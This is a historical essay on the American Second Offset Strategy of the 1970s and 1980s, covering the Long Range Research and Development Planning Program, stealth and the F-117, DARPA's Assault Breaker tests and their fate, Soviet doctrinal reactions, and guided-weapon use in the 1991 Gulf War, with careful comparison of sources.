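# The Second Offset Strategy and Assault Breaker as precedents for military AI

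## The military problem of the 1970s and the American answer

The Second Offset Strategy was an American effort in the 1970s and 1980s to make up for the larger armies of the Soviet Union and its allies with precision weapons, sensors, computing and stealth. The Pentagon uses "offset strategy" to mean a plan that counters an opponent's greater numbers with a different kind of advantage, usually a technical one. The officials who ran the effort called it just "the offset strategy", and it became the second when the Pentagon announced a third in 2014. Officials modelled the third on its two predecessors, as Air Force Magazine (2016) reported, and emphasised robotics and artificial intelligence. This brought a plan for stopping Soviet tanks into arguments about AI, where its admirers treat it as proof that a military can regain a lost advantage by committing early to the right technology.

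The first offset dates from the 1950s. After the Korean War, President Dwight Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union instead of matching the size of its army. According to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, this policy, called the New Look, emphasised large numbers of nuclear weapons and the bombers and missiles to carry them. It suited the 1950s because the United States had by far the larger nuclear force. If Soviet divisions crossed into West Germany, NATO, the Western military alliance, could threaten to use nuclear weapons first and expect Soviet leaders to take the threat seriously.

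### Parity, tanks and air defences

The American nuclear threat lost its force as the Soviet Union caught up. Harold Brown, a physicist who became Secretary of Defense in 1977, told Congress in the *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1981* (1980) that Soviet strategic nuclear forces had gone from well behind the American ones to level with them in fifteen years. Grant (2016), a defence analyst, estimates that the Soviet Union overtook the United States in total warheads in 1978, with 25,393 to 24,243.

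A president who used short-range nuclear weapons against tank columns in Germany now risked an exchange that might escalate to strikes on American cities. The weapons would also explode on allied territory. Van Atta, Cook and colleagues (2003) wrote the second volume of *Transformation and Transition*, a history that the Institute for Defense Analyses produced for DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. They found it hard to imagine European governments permitting the weapons' use early enough to stop a breakthrough.

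The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, outnumbered NATO on the ground. In *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997), William Perry, who ran Pentagon research under Brown, recalled a ratio of about three to one in tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers, and a serious fear that Pact forces would attack through the Fulda Gap, a corridor into West Germany. The ratio is a round figure that one participant recalled twenty years later. Spending estimates from the time also suggested a Soviet advantage. Brown put Soviet investment in weapons, research and military construction at 27 per cent above the American total over the previous decade, and 85 per cent above it in 1979 alone. However, Brown was asking for a bigger budget, and he priced Soviet programmes at what they would have cost in the American economy. When applied to the military effort as a whole, that method counts Soviet conscripts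 at American wages.

Meanwhile, American active-duty forces shrank from 2.25 million people in 1973 to 2.08 million in mid-1976, according to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Department of Defense history. Perry saw no conceivable way to enlarge NATO's armies to match the Pact's, so he called the offset strategy a necessity and "no great leap of brilliance".

NATO had also counted on aircraft to blunt a tank attack, but Soviet-made air defences put that in doubt. When sixteen American F-4 Phantoms bombed the Paul Doumer Bridge in Hanoi in 1972, 27 other aircraft went along to confuse, jam or attack the radars. In the Middle East war of October 1973, Israel had capable pilots and some of the best American aircraft, yet it lost more than 100 planes in 18 days. Egypt's air defences kept working until Israeli ground troops overran them late in the war. At Israel's loss rate,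 Van Atta and colleagues note, NATO's air forces would have lasted only weeks.

### From the planning programme to Brown and Perry

The search for an answer began before Brown or Perry held office. In 1973 DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency funded the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program, which ran until 1975. DARPA's director, Steven Lukasik, chaired the steering committee. The planners wanted to give the president more ways to respond to what they called "limited Soviet aggression". One panel worked through possible wars in Europe and Asia using real maps and targets and realistic timetables. Two others described what weapons would have to do in those wars.

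According to the first volume of *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003), the main idea to come out of this work was that conventional weapons could do some of the work of nuclear ones if they were accurate enough. An analyst of the period, whom Westwick (2021) summarises in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, explained that a target can be destroyed by a small bomb close to it or a big bomb farther away, the role nuclear weapons had played. A follow-up study by the Defense Nuclear Agency forecast in detail how the Warsaw Pact would attack. Its analysts suggested that NATO could disrupt the assault with a few nuclear weapons per army division, or with sufficiently accurate conventional weapons.

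The United States already had accurate bombs by 1973. The year before, laser-guided bombs had brought down North Vietnam's Thanh Hoa Bridge after 871 unsuccessful attacks, by Grant's count. But the bridge was a fixed target, and the bombs needed good visibility and an aircrew close enough to hold a laser beam on it. Hitting tanks that were moving at night, under cloud and far behind the front was much harder.

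The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, took up that problem in its summer study of 1976. By then, Robert Moore of DARPA had combined several existing ideas into a single concept in which airborne radar would find armour deep in enemy territory and guide missiles to it. The board judged that existing technologies, some with achievable modifications, could work together against the second echelon, the follow-on forces behind an attacker's front line. Nobody had yet made an organised attempt to combine them, and the board recommended a demonstration. It also warned that the Army and the Air Force would have to depend on each other more than they ever had. One panel member, Robert Whalen, had an interest in the outcome because he came from the contractor Martin Marietta, whose own battlefield missile was among the options under review. The demonstration became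 DARPA's Assault Breaker programme, which started in 1978.

For most of this period the Pentagon's head of research was Malcolm Currie, who had run the corporate laboratory at Hughes and whose predecessors had all come from nuclear weapons work. *The Cold War Offset Strategy* (Tomes, 2014) dates his start to 1973, while Van Atta and colleagues date it to 1974. Currie chose George Heilmeier, another electronics man, to run DARPA. Heilmeier gathered most of the agency's projects into a few large thrusts, some of them aimed at full demonstrations, and put these in a separate budget category so that a failure or a cut by Congress would not harm the rest. For fiscal year 1977 Currie proposed to spend $4.2 billion on tactical warfare research, almost 40 per cent of the Pentagon's total research request.

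Brown and Perry therefore inherited the concept, the studies behind it and a stealth aircraft already under contract when they arrived in 1977. Heilmeier stayed on for a time and briefed Perry on the thrusts in detail. The new team gave the work priority. Perry turned a technology strategy into a defence strategy backed by the Secretary's authority, and used that authority with the service chiefs and Congress. DARPA's budget almost doubled between 1977 and 1981. Perry also protected a few chosen projects from the services, which had their own ships, tanks and fighters to pay for.

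Brown's own summary, which Grant quotes, was that the Carter administration initiated and developed the programmes, the Reagan administration paid for many of them and the Bush administration used them. It is fair to say that the Carter administration developed them, but to say it initiated them is too generous, given what Lukasik, Currie and Heilmeier had done by 1976.

Some later accounts add Andrew Marshall as a third architect. Tomes notes that Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named him alongside Brown and Perry. Since 1973 Marshall had led the Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and rival military strength over the long term. Van Atta and colleagues give him a smaller role in the 1970s, as one of five well-connected analysts who promoted the new concepts to senior officials. The others were Albert Wohlstetter, Joseph Braddock, Donald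 Hicks and Fred Wikner. Perry's 1997 speech does not mention Marshall. Some of Marshall's influence may have escaped Van Atta and colleagues, since DARPA paid for their work and they relied on interviews with the people who had run research. Still, "promoter" fits their findings better than "architect". Marshall's work on Soviet military theory came later.

### See, hit, destroy

Early in 1978, in testimony that Grant quotes, Perry told Congress that precision weapons were meant to let American forces see every important target on the battlefield at all times, hit directly any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a better warhead doesn't help if no sensor has found the tank. If, hypothetically, each step worked four times in five, the whole sequence would work only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

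Perry also argued to Congress that the United States could avoid competing "tank for tank" by shifting the contest to an area where it had a lasting lead.

In the 1997 speech, Perry said the strategy combined precision strike, stealth aircraft to deliver the weapons, and an intelligence and reconnaissance system to find the targets. He called the combination a "reconnaissance strike force". Stealth was not among the three aims of 1978, probably because Perry's testimony was public. The Pentagon had moved the stealth project to its highest level of secrecy in 1976 and, Westwick writes, did not disclose its existence until 1980.

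Perry recalled that critics expected the confusion of combat to make the technology useless and thought it too complicated for ordinary soldiers to operate and maintain. Both concerns were reasonable, and testing on a desert range could not have settled them.

Cheap computing made the scheme conceivable. Smaller and faster computers and sensors were making it possible to identify distant targets and strike them accurately, and Tomes credits Perry with seeing how quickly the microchip was creating new possibilities. The Soviet Union would also struggle to respond in this field. The Soviets bought and stole computer technology more than they created it, according to Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, while a Western embargo was meant to keep it from them. Heilmeier (1975), in *Technology Holds Key to U.S. National Security*, claimed technological superiority for the United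 States but saw reasons for concern about its future. A history marking DARPA's sixtieth anniversary lists artificial intelligence, along with stealth, among the efforts that Heilmeier scaled up in 1975.

### Stealth: from a Soviet paper to the F-117

Among the offset programmes, computing's contribution is easiest to follow in stealth. A radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way to an aircraft, and the echo weakens by the same rule on its way back, so the returning signal falls off with the fourth power of the distance. The greatest range at which a radar can detect an aircraft therefore grows only with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears on radar. DARPA and the Air Force wanted to cut detection range by a factor of ten, which meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10⁴, or ten thousand.

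The same arithmetic shows why gradual improvements had not been enough. Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section reduces the range at which it can be detected by only 16 per cent. Designers of earlier reconnaissance aircraft had added stealth features only where they did little harm to the aerodynamics, and that approach could never have reduced the cross-section by a factor of ten thousand.

The project began in 1974, when Chuck Myers, who directed air warfare programmes in Currie's office, told Moore his idea for a combat aircraft that would be very hard to detect, which he called "Harvey" after the invisible rabbit in the play. Currie had just complained that Pentagon research lacked innovation and had asked for radical ideas, so Moore put this one forward. DARPA paid several aircraft firms for studies but left out Lockheed, because it had not been active in tactical aircraft and its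 earlier work on radar reflection for the CIA was secret. Lockheed asked to take part without payment, and Heilmeier agreed after some deliberation.

An aircraft's shape affects its radar reflection more than radar-absorbing paint does. Physicists knew how to calculate the reflection from plates, cylinders and cones, but doing so for a whole aircraft required an enormous amount of computation. In 1975 a Lockheed engineer, Denys Overholser, came across a 1966 paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which the Air Force had recently translated from the open Russian literature. Ufimtsev had filled gaps in the existing theory of how radar waves scatter, but his formulas worked only for certain simple shapes. Overholser realized that if engineers designed an aircraft using only those shapes, a computer could predict its entire reflection.

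Lockheed had a first program, ECHO I, running in less than six weeks, and tests on models confirmed its predictions. The engineers could now use the calculation to design an aircraft as well as to check one. The F-117 has flat, faceted panels because the mathematics had to be simple enough to solve. Such shapes also tend to be unstable in the air and need corrections faster than a human pilot can make them. A second set of computers made these corrections, using electronic flight controls on which NASA and the Air Force had supported research for more than a decade.

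Northrop also helped develop stealth, though the story is often told as Lockheed's alone. According to Van Atta and colleagues, Northrop started with the more comprehensive methods for predicting radar reflection, and Westwick finds that its team in particular recognised Ufimtsev's theory as a breakthrough. But Lockheed's managers explicitly put radar experts in charge of the design, while Northrop gave its aerodynamicists a stronger voice, ended up with a compromise and lost. Lockheed's win therefore depended on who had authority over the design as well as on good software. Northrop's preference for curves later proved useful in the B-2 bomber.

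Winning the Air Force's support was harder than solving the physics. Its leaders saw limited value in a strike aircraft that was slow, manoeuvred badly and could fly only at night, and they wanted the money for what became the F-16 fighter. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without their backing. Currie secured it by agreeing with General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff, that the service would support the project as long as the funds did not come out of its existing programmes.

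Lockheed won the contract for two test aircraft, and the programme, Have Blue, began in 1976. (The stealth chapter by Van Atta and colleagues places Perry in Currie's post when the competition ended, but Perry took over only in 1977.) The aircraft were deliberately small and bare, weighing at most 12,500 pounds at take-off, against 52,500 for the later F-117. They had no weapons equipment, pressurised cockpit or means of refuelling in the air. The first flight came 20 months after the contract. Both aircraft crashed, the second with only two or three planned flights left, but by then the tests had shown that a plane could fly with the very low radar cross-section that the software had predicted.

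Perry wanted to turn this into a weapon at once. Brown agreed that only the technology, not funding, should limit how fast the work went, and the Pentagon skipped the usual development and prototype stage, aiming to have aircraft in service within four years. Perry chaired a review every two months and made the decisions himself, without a vote. The Air Force's programme manager had orders to report bureaucratic delays as well as technical ones, and Perry dealt with them personally. After he had stepped in a few times, there were far fewer of them. He also set up one office for all stealth work. This included research on how to defeat stealth, which gave the programme some internal criticism when most outsiders had no access to it.

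Secrecy also kept most of Congress away, with only special subcommittees informed about the work. This was convenient for the engineers but, as Westwick points out, it weakened democratic oversight. The first F-117 arrived in 1981, and the Air Force had 59 of them by 1990. Assault Breaker was an open programme without that protection. It needed two services to cooperate, and its tests were still under way when Brown and Perry left office in January 1981.

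## Assault Breaker: how it worked, what the tests showed and what became of it

Assault Breaker was meant to attack the second echelon without using nuclear weapons or sending pilots through Soviet-made air defences. Pentagon officials believed it could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to keep the reinforcing divisions from exploiting a breakthrough. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the work in February 1981. Its report, *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker*, divides an attack into eleven steps.

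### One attack in eleven steps

An aircraft circles behind NATO's front line and surveys a chosen area on the far side with a radar called Pave Mover (step 1). The radar alternates between producing detailed images of the ground and tracking moving vehicles. Earlier radars could do only one of these well. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991) reports that the Air Force had a radar that produced detailed images but tracked moving vehicles poorly, while the Army was developing a helicopter radar that could track them but lacked range and resolution.

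The aircraft sends its data to a ground station (2), which processes them and picks out possible targets (3). A battlefield commander then decides what to attack (4). The radar keeps tracking the target while a crew launches a missile (5), which flies towards the point where it will release its submunitions (6). If the target is standing still, the missile can rely on inertial guidance, which calculates its position from its own movements. If the target is moving, the radar tracks the missile and the vehicles together (7) and sends the missile updated positions (8). The missile releases its submunitions (9), which find the tanks (10), fly to them and detonate (11).

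The updates mattered because the submunitions could search only a limited area. A column driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in three minutes, and the submunitions could scan a strip at most about a kilometre wide. Engineers therefore used the reach of the submunitions to calculate a "basket", the region of space and time in which the missile had to release them, and then used the basket to calculate how accurate the guidance had to be.

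GAO pointed out that all eleven steps have to succeed. To illustrate with invented figures, if each step worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed 57 per cent of the time (0.95¹¹ = 0.57). At 90 per cent per step, it would succeed 31 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, since jamming could spoil several at once. The calculation also assumes a single missile, but a commander could fire more.

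### Two ways to hit a tank

Pave Mover could guide a missile to a group of vehicles, but the submunitions had to find individual tanks without further help. Software in each submunition selected a target within the area the commander had chosen. This was an early and narrow form of automatic target recognition, in which software identifies targets in sensor data without a person. Both submunitions that reached the final tests looked for heat, typically from a tank's engine compartment, and attacked from above, where the armour is thinner.

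General Dynamics built the Terminally Guided Submunition, which flew into the tank. It was designed to fall to a height of a few hundred metres, level out into a glide and scan from side to side across a strip 500 to 1,000 metres wide. When its infrared seeker detected something that matched a tank, it steered towards it with its fins, and an armour-piercing charge exploded on impact. Avco's submunition, Skeet, scanned the ground as it fell and, if it detected a target, fired a metal penetrator down at it from about 100 metres.

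Each design had its advantages. Weapons of Skeet's type cost five to ten times less, according to the 2003 history by Van Atta and colleagues, while the guided type could search an area some fifty times larger and pierce thicker armour. (Another chapter of that history has the General Dynamics weapon firing a penetrating rod, which seems to mix up the two designs.)

### BETA and the problem of too much data

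Radar alone would miss some important targets, such as a command post that stood still but sent radio signals. In 1977 Perry set up a companion project called BETA (Battlefield Exploitation and Target Acquisition) to combine reports from several sensors into one picture of where targets were, a process called data fusion. Planners expected several hundred thousand objects of possible interest on a European battlefield, and they wanted BETA to reduce these to perhaps a few thousand likely targets almost as fast as the reports came in. It was meant to do this by checking each report for errors, filtering it and looking for others that matched.

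The planners wrongly assumed that existing software could handle most of this. Writing new software delayed the project and forced them to cut functions. After a trial run that only partly worked, BETA missed the NATO exercise they had prepared it for, though it passed a later demonstration in 1981 on recorded data. A 1984 review by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Van Atta and colleagues summarised in 1991, found that BETA was late, over budget and less capable than promised.

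DARPA planned to connect BETA to Assault Breaker but ran out of time, and none of the Assault Breaker tests used it. The 1982 results therefore don't show whether a computer could have sorted out a crowded battlefield. One BETA system went to Europe, where around 1990 it was still the only automated fusion system available, although it took data from only a few sensors and its users often treated it as a communications facility. The Pentagon spent about $56 million on BETA. The Army and the Air Force wanted different things from a successor, and Perry let them develop two.

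### Four years of testing

DARPA managed Assault Breaker itself, without an industrial contractor to integrate the parts, and had at least two companies compete on each main component. Hughes and Norden built rival radars. Martin Marietta turned the Patriot air-defence missile into a test missile called the T-16, and LTV turned the Lance, an Army battlefield missile, into the T-22. Both could carry 20 submunitions roughly 100 kilometres or slightly more, according to *Assault Breaker* (Parsch, 2003), an entry in a directory of American missiles. Congress doubted the programme's management and at first withheld funding, so DARPA began with money it already had.

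DARPA did the work in four phases. It first checked that the component technologies existed and could form a feasible system, then tested the critical ones in parallel. Next it joined them in increasingly complex combinations, and finally it tested the combined system against tanks at White Sands in New Mexico.

The components did fairly well. Engineers tested whether the seekers could tell a tank from a warm background by flying them over targets on helicopters and mounting them on towers. Both missiles reached the accuracy they needed, and radars on the ground and in the air steered them in flight. But the submunitions that used millimetre-wave radar to find their targets failed their free-fall tests, and DARPA dropped them late in fiscal year 1980. That was a loss for a weapon meant for use in Germany, because millimetre waves get through cloud and smoke better than infrared does.

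Software was again harder than expected. Pave Mover measured positions relative to a moving aircraft, but the missile's guidance measured them relative to the ground. The computers had to convert between the two while the radar also searched for targets. Problems with the radar delayed the programme by about a year.

The final tests took place in late 1982. After several failures, five General Dynamics submunitions hit five stationary tanks, one each. Skeet hit nothing in these tests.

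The 2003 history by Van Atta and colleagues gives conflicting accounts of how the five submunitions reached their targets. Its summary and one chapter say a missile released them, while another chapter says an aircraft dropped them. A missile almost certainly released them, because the 1991 history by Van Atta and colleagues places the five hits within the combined tests of radar, missile and submunitions. The mention of an aircraft may come from the free-fall trials of 1980. The 2003 summary is wrong, however, to say that an airborne radar guided the missile. Both histories report elsewhere that a ground-based radar stood in for Pave Mover in the final tests.

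Five hits in five attempts is also a small sample. If the true chance of a hit were 55 per cent, five in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ = 0.05). The result therefore shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the hit rate was above 55 per cent under the conditions of that day. This calculation assumes the five attempts were independent and leaves out the earlier failures. Parsch counts 14 test flights in 1981 and 1982 and reports that relatively few went without problems.

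The test conditions were easier than the Pentagon had planned. In 1981 it told the Senate that the last two shots with each missile would be against moving targets, with the whole system working together. Parsch writes that the system was never tested against several moving targets at once, the situation it was meant for. Engineers had tested armour penetration separately so that they could use inert submunitions in the system tests. The five hits are therefore better evidence that the weapons could find and reach a tank than that they could destroy one.

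### What it cost and what GAO doubted

GAO put the cost of the demonstration at roughly $130 million through 1982. Van Atta and colleagues, using DARPA records, reported in 1991 that Assault Breaker and earlier related studies cost about $155 million, and that Pave Mover and the radar project before it cost about $50 million, for a total of just over $200 million. The services spent nearly as much on their own corresponding programmes.

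A working force would have cost far more. The services' preliminary estimate was $5.3 billion for the minimum force needed to cover the fronts of two American army corps. About $4.2 billion of this was for a new Army missile system, which was also to have nuclear warheads. The estimate allowed for only five radars, but early Pentagon analysis suggested that many more might be necessary.

GAO reviewed the demonstration plan nearly two years before the final tests and doubted that it would produce enough evidence to justify full-scale development, the expensive stage before production. The demonstration would simulate command, control and communications instead of testing them, although a real attack would need almost immediate decisions and secure links that resisted jamming. An Army study had called the test conditions "benign". Another study found that the tests would not expose the seekers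 to the terrain, weather or countermeasures they would meet in Europe.

The radar had a more basic weakness. It could detect vehicles, but DARPA had not designed the test version to tell tanks from trucks and other less valuable targets, and did not plan to test for this. An Army and Air Force working group had warned in June 1980 that the whole concept might fail without this ability, since a commander could waste expensive missiles on supply columns. The designers had also assumed that enemy tanks would travel in certain groupings, but nobody had formally analysed whether Soviet commanders would spread their tanks out, or otherwise change their behaviour, once they knew about the weapon.

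GAO also found the management too weak. A small group in the Secretary of Defense's office and some temporary committees were overseeing a weapon that two services would have to operate together. GAO recommended a permanent office, but Pentagon officials replied that it was too early for one.

DARPA wanted to learn whether the parts could work together at all, so some of this criticism applied a standard that the agency had never set out to meet. Its director, Robert Fossum, had approved the programme despite worrying that the system was "fragile", because it joined many capabilities unproven in combat. The final test succeeded by DARPA's standard, and Van Atta and colleagues concluded in 1991 that the services had enough evidence to begin serious development. They added that a simplified test was probably all that the money and schedule allowed.

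But the test did not address GAO's doubts about a real battlefield. General Donald Keith, who ran Army research and acquisition, had told the House in 1981 that a successful demonstration would prove that the infrared sensor worked, but that engineers would still have to make the sensor and the warhead small enough to fit together inside a missile.

### Why the services split it up

The Army and the Air Force never adopted Assault Breaker as a single system. Under the plan, the Army would have fired missiles at targets that only the Air Force's Pave Mover radar could detect. Army officials feared that the aircraft carrying it would be busy elsewhere when they needed it, and they preferred to keep their own helicopter radar. The Air Force saw Pave Mover as a way to direct its own aircraft against the same targets. By long-standing agreement, the Army covered the near battlefield and the Air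 Force struck deeper, and a long-range Army missile blurred that division.

Budget concerns made cooperation harder. The Army was buying the M1 tank and the Air Force was buying F-15 and F-16 fighters, and a missile that could destroy tanks from a hundred kilometres away might make Congress ask how many of those tanks and fighters the services needed. Robert Moore of DARPA recalled a senior general telling him in 1978 that "the Army doesn't like missiles". The missile work survived largely because other parts of the Army wanted a successor to the Lance. General Donn Starry, who ran Army training and doctrine, and General William Creech, who ran the Air Force's tactical command, both favoured working together against Soviet tanks, but neither set his service's budget.

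The services also disagreed about what kind of missile to build. The Army wanted a ballistic missile fired from the ground. The Air Force's munitions developers disliked the idea of launching a ballistic missile from a fighter and preferred a cruise missile that could loiter over an area until it found a target.

The Pentagon tried to keep the Army and Air Force parts of Assault Breaker together. It merged the two missile efforts into a joint programme in 1982 and 1983, cancelled the Army's helicopter radar and turned Pave Mover into a joint project under Air Force leadership. In May 1984 the two chiefs of staff agreed to share one radar aircraft, which the Air Force would fly with dedicated support for Army commanders. They also agreed that each service would build its own missile. Four months later the Air Force withdrew its staff from the joint missile office.

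Parsch attributes the programme's end in 1982 to high costs and limited success. Van Atta and colleagues, in both histories, instead say that the demonstration was complete and the services then declined to adopt the whole system. Their explanation fits the evidence better, since DARPA had always planned to hand the work over after the tests and the services went on to spend billions on the separate parts.

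### What reached the field

Pave Mover became the Joint Surveillance Target Attack Radar System, or JSTARS, which carried its radar on a converted Boeing 707. The aircraft first flew with the radar in December 1988 and was still in development when it served in the Gulf War. JSTARS could find and track vehicles over a wide area, but its developers put off the harder job of guiding missiles in flight. As late as 2003 it could not send a missile an updated target position, so steps 7 and 8 of the original attack were still missing.

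The T-22 led to the Army Tactical Missile System, or ATACMS. The Army designed the missile to fit a rocket launcher it was already buying, so it didn't need new units to operate it, which probably helped ATACMS win acceptance. But the first versions carried unguided bomblets for use against missile sites, supply depots and other soft targets, and the Army put off the tank-killing version.

That version was to carry thirteen submunitions called BAT, for Brilliant Anti-Armor, which listened for vehicles and then homed in on their heat. BAT began as a secret programme in 1984 and was originally meant for a different missile. The Pentagon cancelled that missile after its estimated unit cost rose from $728,000 to more than $2 million. The Army received a limited number of BATs from 2002. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled the ATACMS version that carried BAT and the work on an improved BAT.

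Skeet hit nothing in the final tests of 1982, but it later entered service as the core of the Air Force's Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that releases canisters holding four Skeet projectiles each. Its simplicity helped, since neither the bomb nor the canisters need guidance, and its low cost may have helped too. The Air Force took almost fifteen years to field the weapon, and by then the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. The weapon also lacked the range that Assault Breaker was meant to provide, because an aircraft had to carry it to the target.

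DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, a page in the agency's timeline of innovations, is more generous, saying the programme laid the foundation for several weapons that were "fielded with high success". The page lists JSTARS and the Global Hawk drone, and DARPA also credits the programme with ATACMS and BAT. The claims for JSTARS and ATACMS are sound. The Global Hawk claim is doubtful, since Van Atta and colleagues wrote in 2003 that drones were not part of Assault Breaker and traced Global Hawk to a separate effort in the 1990s. The evidence on BAT is mixed, because Van Atta and colleagues listed it among the technologies with roots in the programme, but one of their chapters reports that the Army was already paying for BAT in 1980 and that DARPA contributed no significant money.

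Overall, they concluded that the transition from a proven concept to a fielded, integrated system "largely failed", mainly because it took too long. They still credited DARPA with testing the complete concept of striking deep behind the front, and with making it prominent enough to keep some money going to its supporters in the services. They thought this might have been a bigger contribution than any single device. The results also encouraged General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander, and NATO adopted attacks on follow-on forces as one of its critical tasks. West Germany still had serious reservations about the missile, fearing that ballistic missiles fired deep into the Soviet rear could start a nuclear war on German soil.

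It is harder to judge how much would have happened without Assault Breaker. Van Atta and colleagues observed in 1991 that, from a distance, the services might appear to be following the plans they had before the programme began. The Army was getting the new Lance missile it had wanted, and the Air Force was still developing the surveillance radar and cruise missile it had preferred. The clearest change Van Atta and colleagues could identify was the shared radar aircraft, an Air Force plane with Army operators on board.

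## Soviet reactions and the 1991 Gulf War

Admirers of the Second Offset Strategy argue that it unsettled Soviet commanders before most of its weapons were in service, and that those weapons then proved effective against Iraq in 1991. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from Soviet officers' writings and military exercises.

### Ogarkov and the reconnaissance-strike complex

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, was the best-known Soviet officer to warn about the new weapons. In May 1984 he told the army newspaper *Red Star* that conventional weapons were becoming "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction" (translated by FitzGerald in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, 1986). He expected them to make the opening operations of a war far more important. A year earlier, his list of the new means of war had included "reconnaissance-strike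 complexes", the Soviet term for battle networks that find and hit targets at long range.

Later American accounts tend to merge the two statements. Ogarkov's 1984 remark, as FitzGerald quotes it, was about conventional weapons in general. He was also concerned about lasers and other weapons "based on new physical principles", which had nothing to do with Assault Breaker. He had been urging Soviet forces to adopt new technology since 1971, so he had reason to stress the danger. He also thought nuclear weapons were losing their military use because any attacker would suffer devastating retaliation, which made conventional weapons more important regardless of what the Americans built.

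However, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, held a similar view to Ogarkov's. He wrote in 1984 that the new conventional weapons approached tactical nuclear ones in destructive force.

In *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Dima Adamsky, a scholar of military innovation, traces the Soviet debate to the mid-1970s, before NATO had settled on its doctrines for deep attack. Soviet theorists believed they were seeing the century's third revolution in warfare, after mechanisation and nuclear missiles. They then studied Western weapons and exercises closely, and in 1978 Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise.

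Deep attack threatened a basic part of the Soviet war plan. Soviet commanders intended to hold the second echelon back so that NATO's nuclear weapons would not catch their forces massed together, but accurate conventional weapons could reach the waiting echelon.

The Soviet Union responded with new plans and exercises as well as articles. In 1983 the General Staff drew up its first concept for fighting a future war with conventional weapons alone. From 1984 Soviet forces held large manoeuvres to practise defence on a strategic scale. Adamsky attributes these manoeuvres to the new military thinking, not to Mikhail Gorbachev's later reforms. Soviet theorists also developed ideas for their own reconnaissance-strike complexes, but the Soviet Union never put its theory into practice.

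### How Marshall's office used the Soviet theory

Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment noticed these writings in the second half of the 1970s. Marshall recalled in his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that Americans were laying the groundwork for the change while Soviet theorists thought about its consequences. Since the Soviets seemed so worried, his office concluded it would be useful to "intensify those concerns" by investing more in such systems. He wrote this more than twenty years later and named no programme funded for this reason.

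In late 1990 or early 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer who had recently joined the office, to assess whether the Soviet theorists were right. According to CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, they had predicted that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would fundamentally change how wars were fought. Krepinevich consulted panels of experts and finished the assessment in July 1992. Marshall summed up the result as a consensus that "the Russian theorists were right".

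The assessment compared the period with the 1920s and 1930s and concluded that armed forces would need new ways of fighting and new organisations as well as new weapons. It therefore raised management questions for senior officials, such as how to protect innovative officers and buy small numbers of new weapons for experimental units.

The agreement between Soviet and American theorists is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the Soviets developed their theory partly by studying American weapons and the Americans then started from the Soviet theory. The word "revolution" is also open to dispute. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, dates the first modern battle network to the Battle of Britain in 1940 and the first combat successes of recognisably modern guided munitions to 1943. He points out that a change that had already taken six decades could just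 as easily be called evolution.

### Did Assault Breaker help end the Cold War?

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, argued in a 2016 speech, published as *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*, that the offset strategy "contributed in no small way to the end of the cold war". He reasoned that it had made Soviet war plans obsolete and that the Soviet economy probably could not have paid for new ones. He relied on the historian Norman Friedman for Assault Breaker's effect. Friedman called the programme a disaster for the Soviets because they believed the Americans were "scientific magicians". Work cited only "the historical record" for the strategy's wider effect on Soviet planners.

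The Soviet evidence shows that officers were worried and changed their doctrine and exercises, but not that Soviet leaders gave up a plan to attack, or that fear of American precision weapons led to the political decisions that ended the Cold War. The timing also makes it hard to give Assault Breaker the main credit. Soviet intelligence issued its warning in 1978, the year the programme began and four years before its final tests. The Soviets were reacting to a broad trend in Western weapons, of which Assault Breaker was one prominent example.

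In *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth* (2015), Tomes makes the related claim that late in the Cold War, Soviet planners recommended a "pause" in buying weapons until they could counter the American ones. He gives no source, and later in the article he links the recommendation to what the planners saw in the Gulf War. By then the Warsaw Pact was breaking up, so a pause would have come too late to help end the Cold War.

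Tomes is more cautious about deterrence, noting that when it succeeds, its return on investment is hard to assess because no war takes place. Perry said in 1997 that the strategy was, thankfully, never tested against the Soviet Union. The American programmes seem to have made Soviet commanders less confident and probably strengthened deterrence. The claim that they helped end the Cold War rests mostly on American recollection and inference.

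### What the weapons did in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, and the main ground campaign lasted only 100 hours, ending on 28 February. The war was the first large combat test of the offset weapons, though their designers had planned for a war with the Soviet Union.

Most of the bombs the coalition dropped were unguided. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), guided munitions made up 8 per cent of the tonnage but 84 per cent of the cost. The coalition used about nineteen unguided munitions for every guided one. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided bomb more than $30,000.

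The F-117 stealth aircraft flew about 1,300 combat sorties, roughly 3 per cent of the 40,000 air-to-ground sorties GAO counted. Iraq did not shoot down or damage any F-117s.

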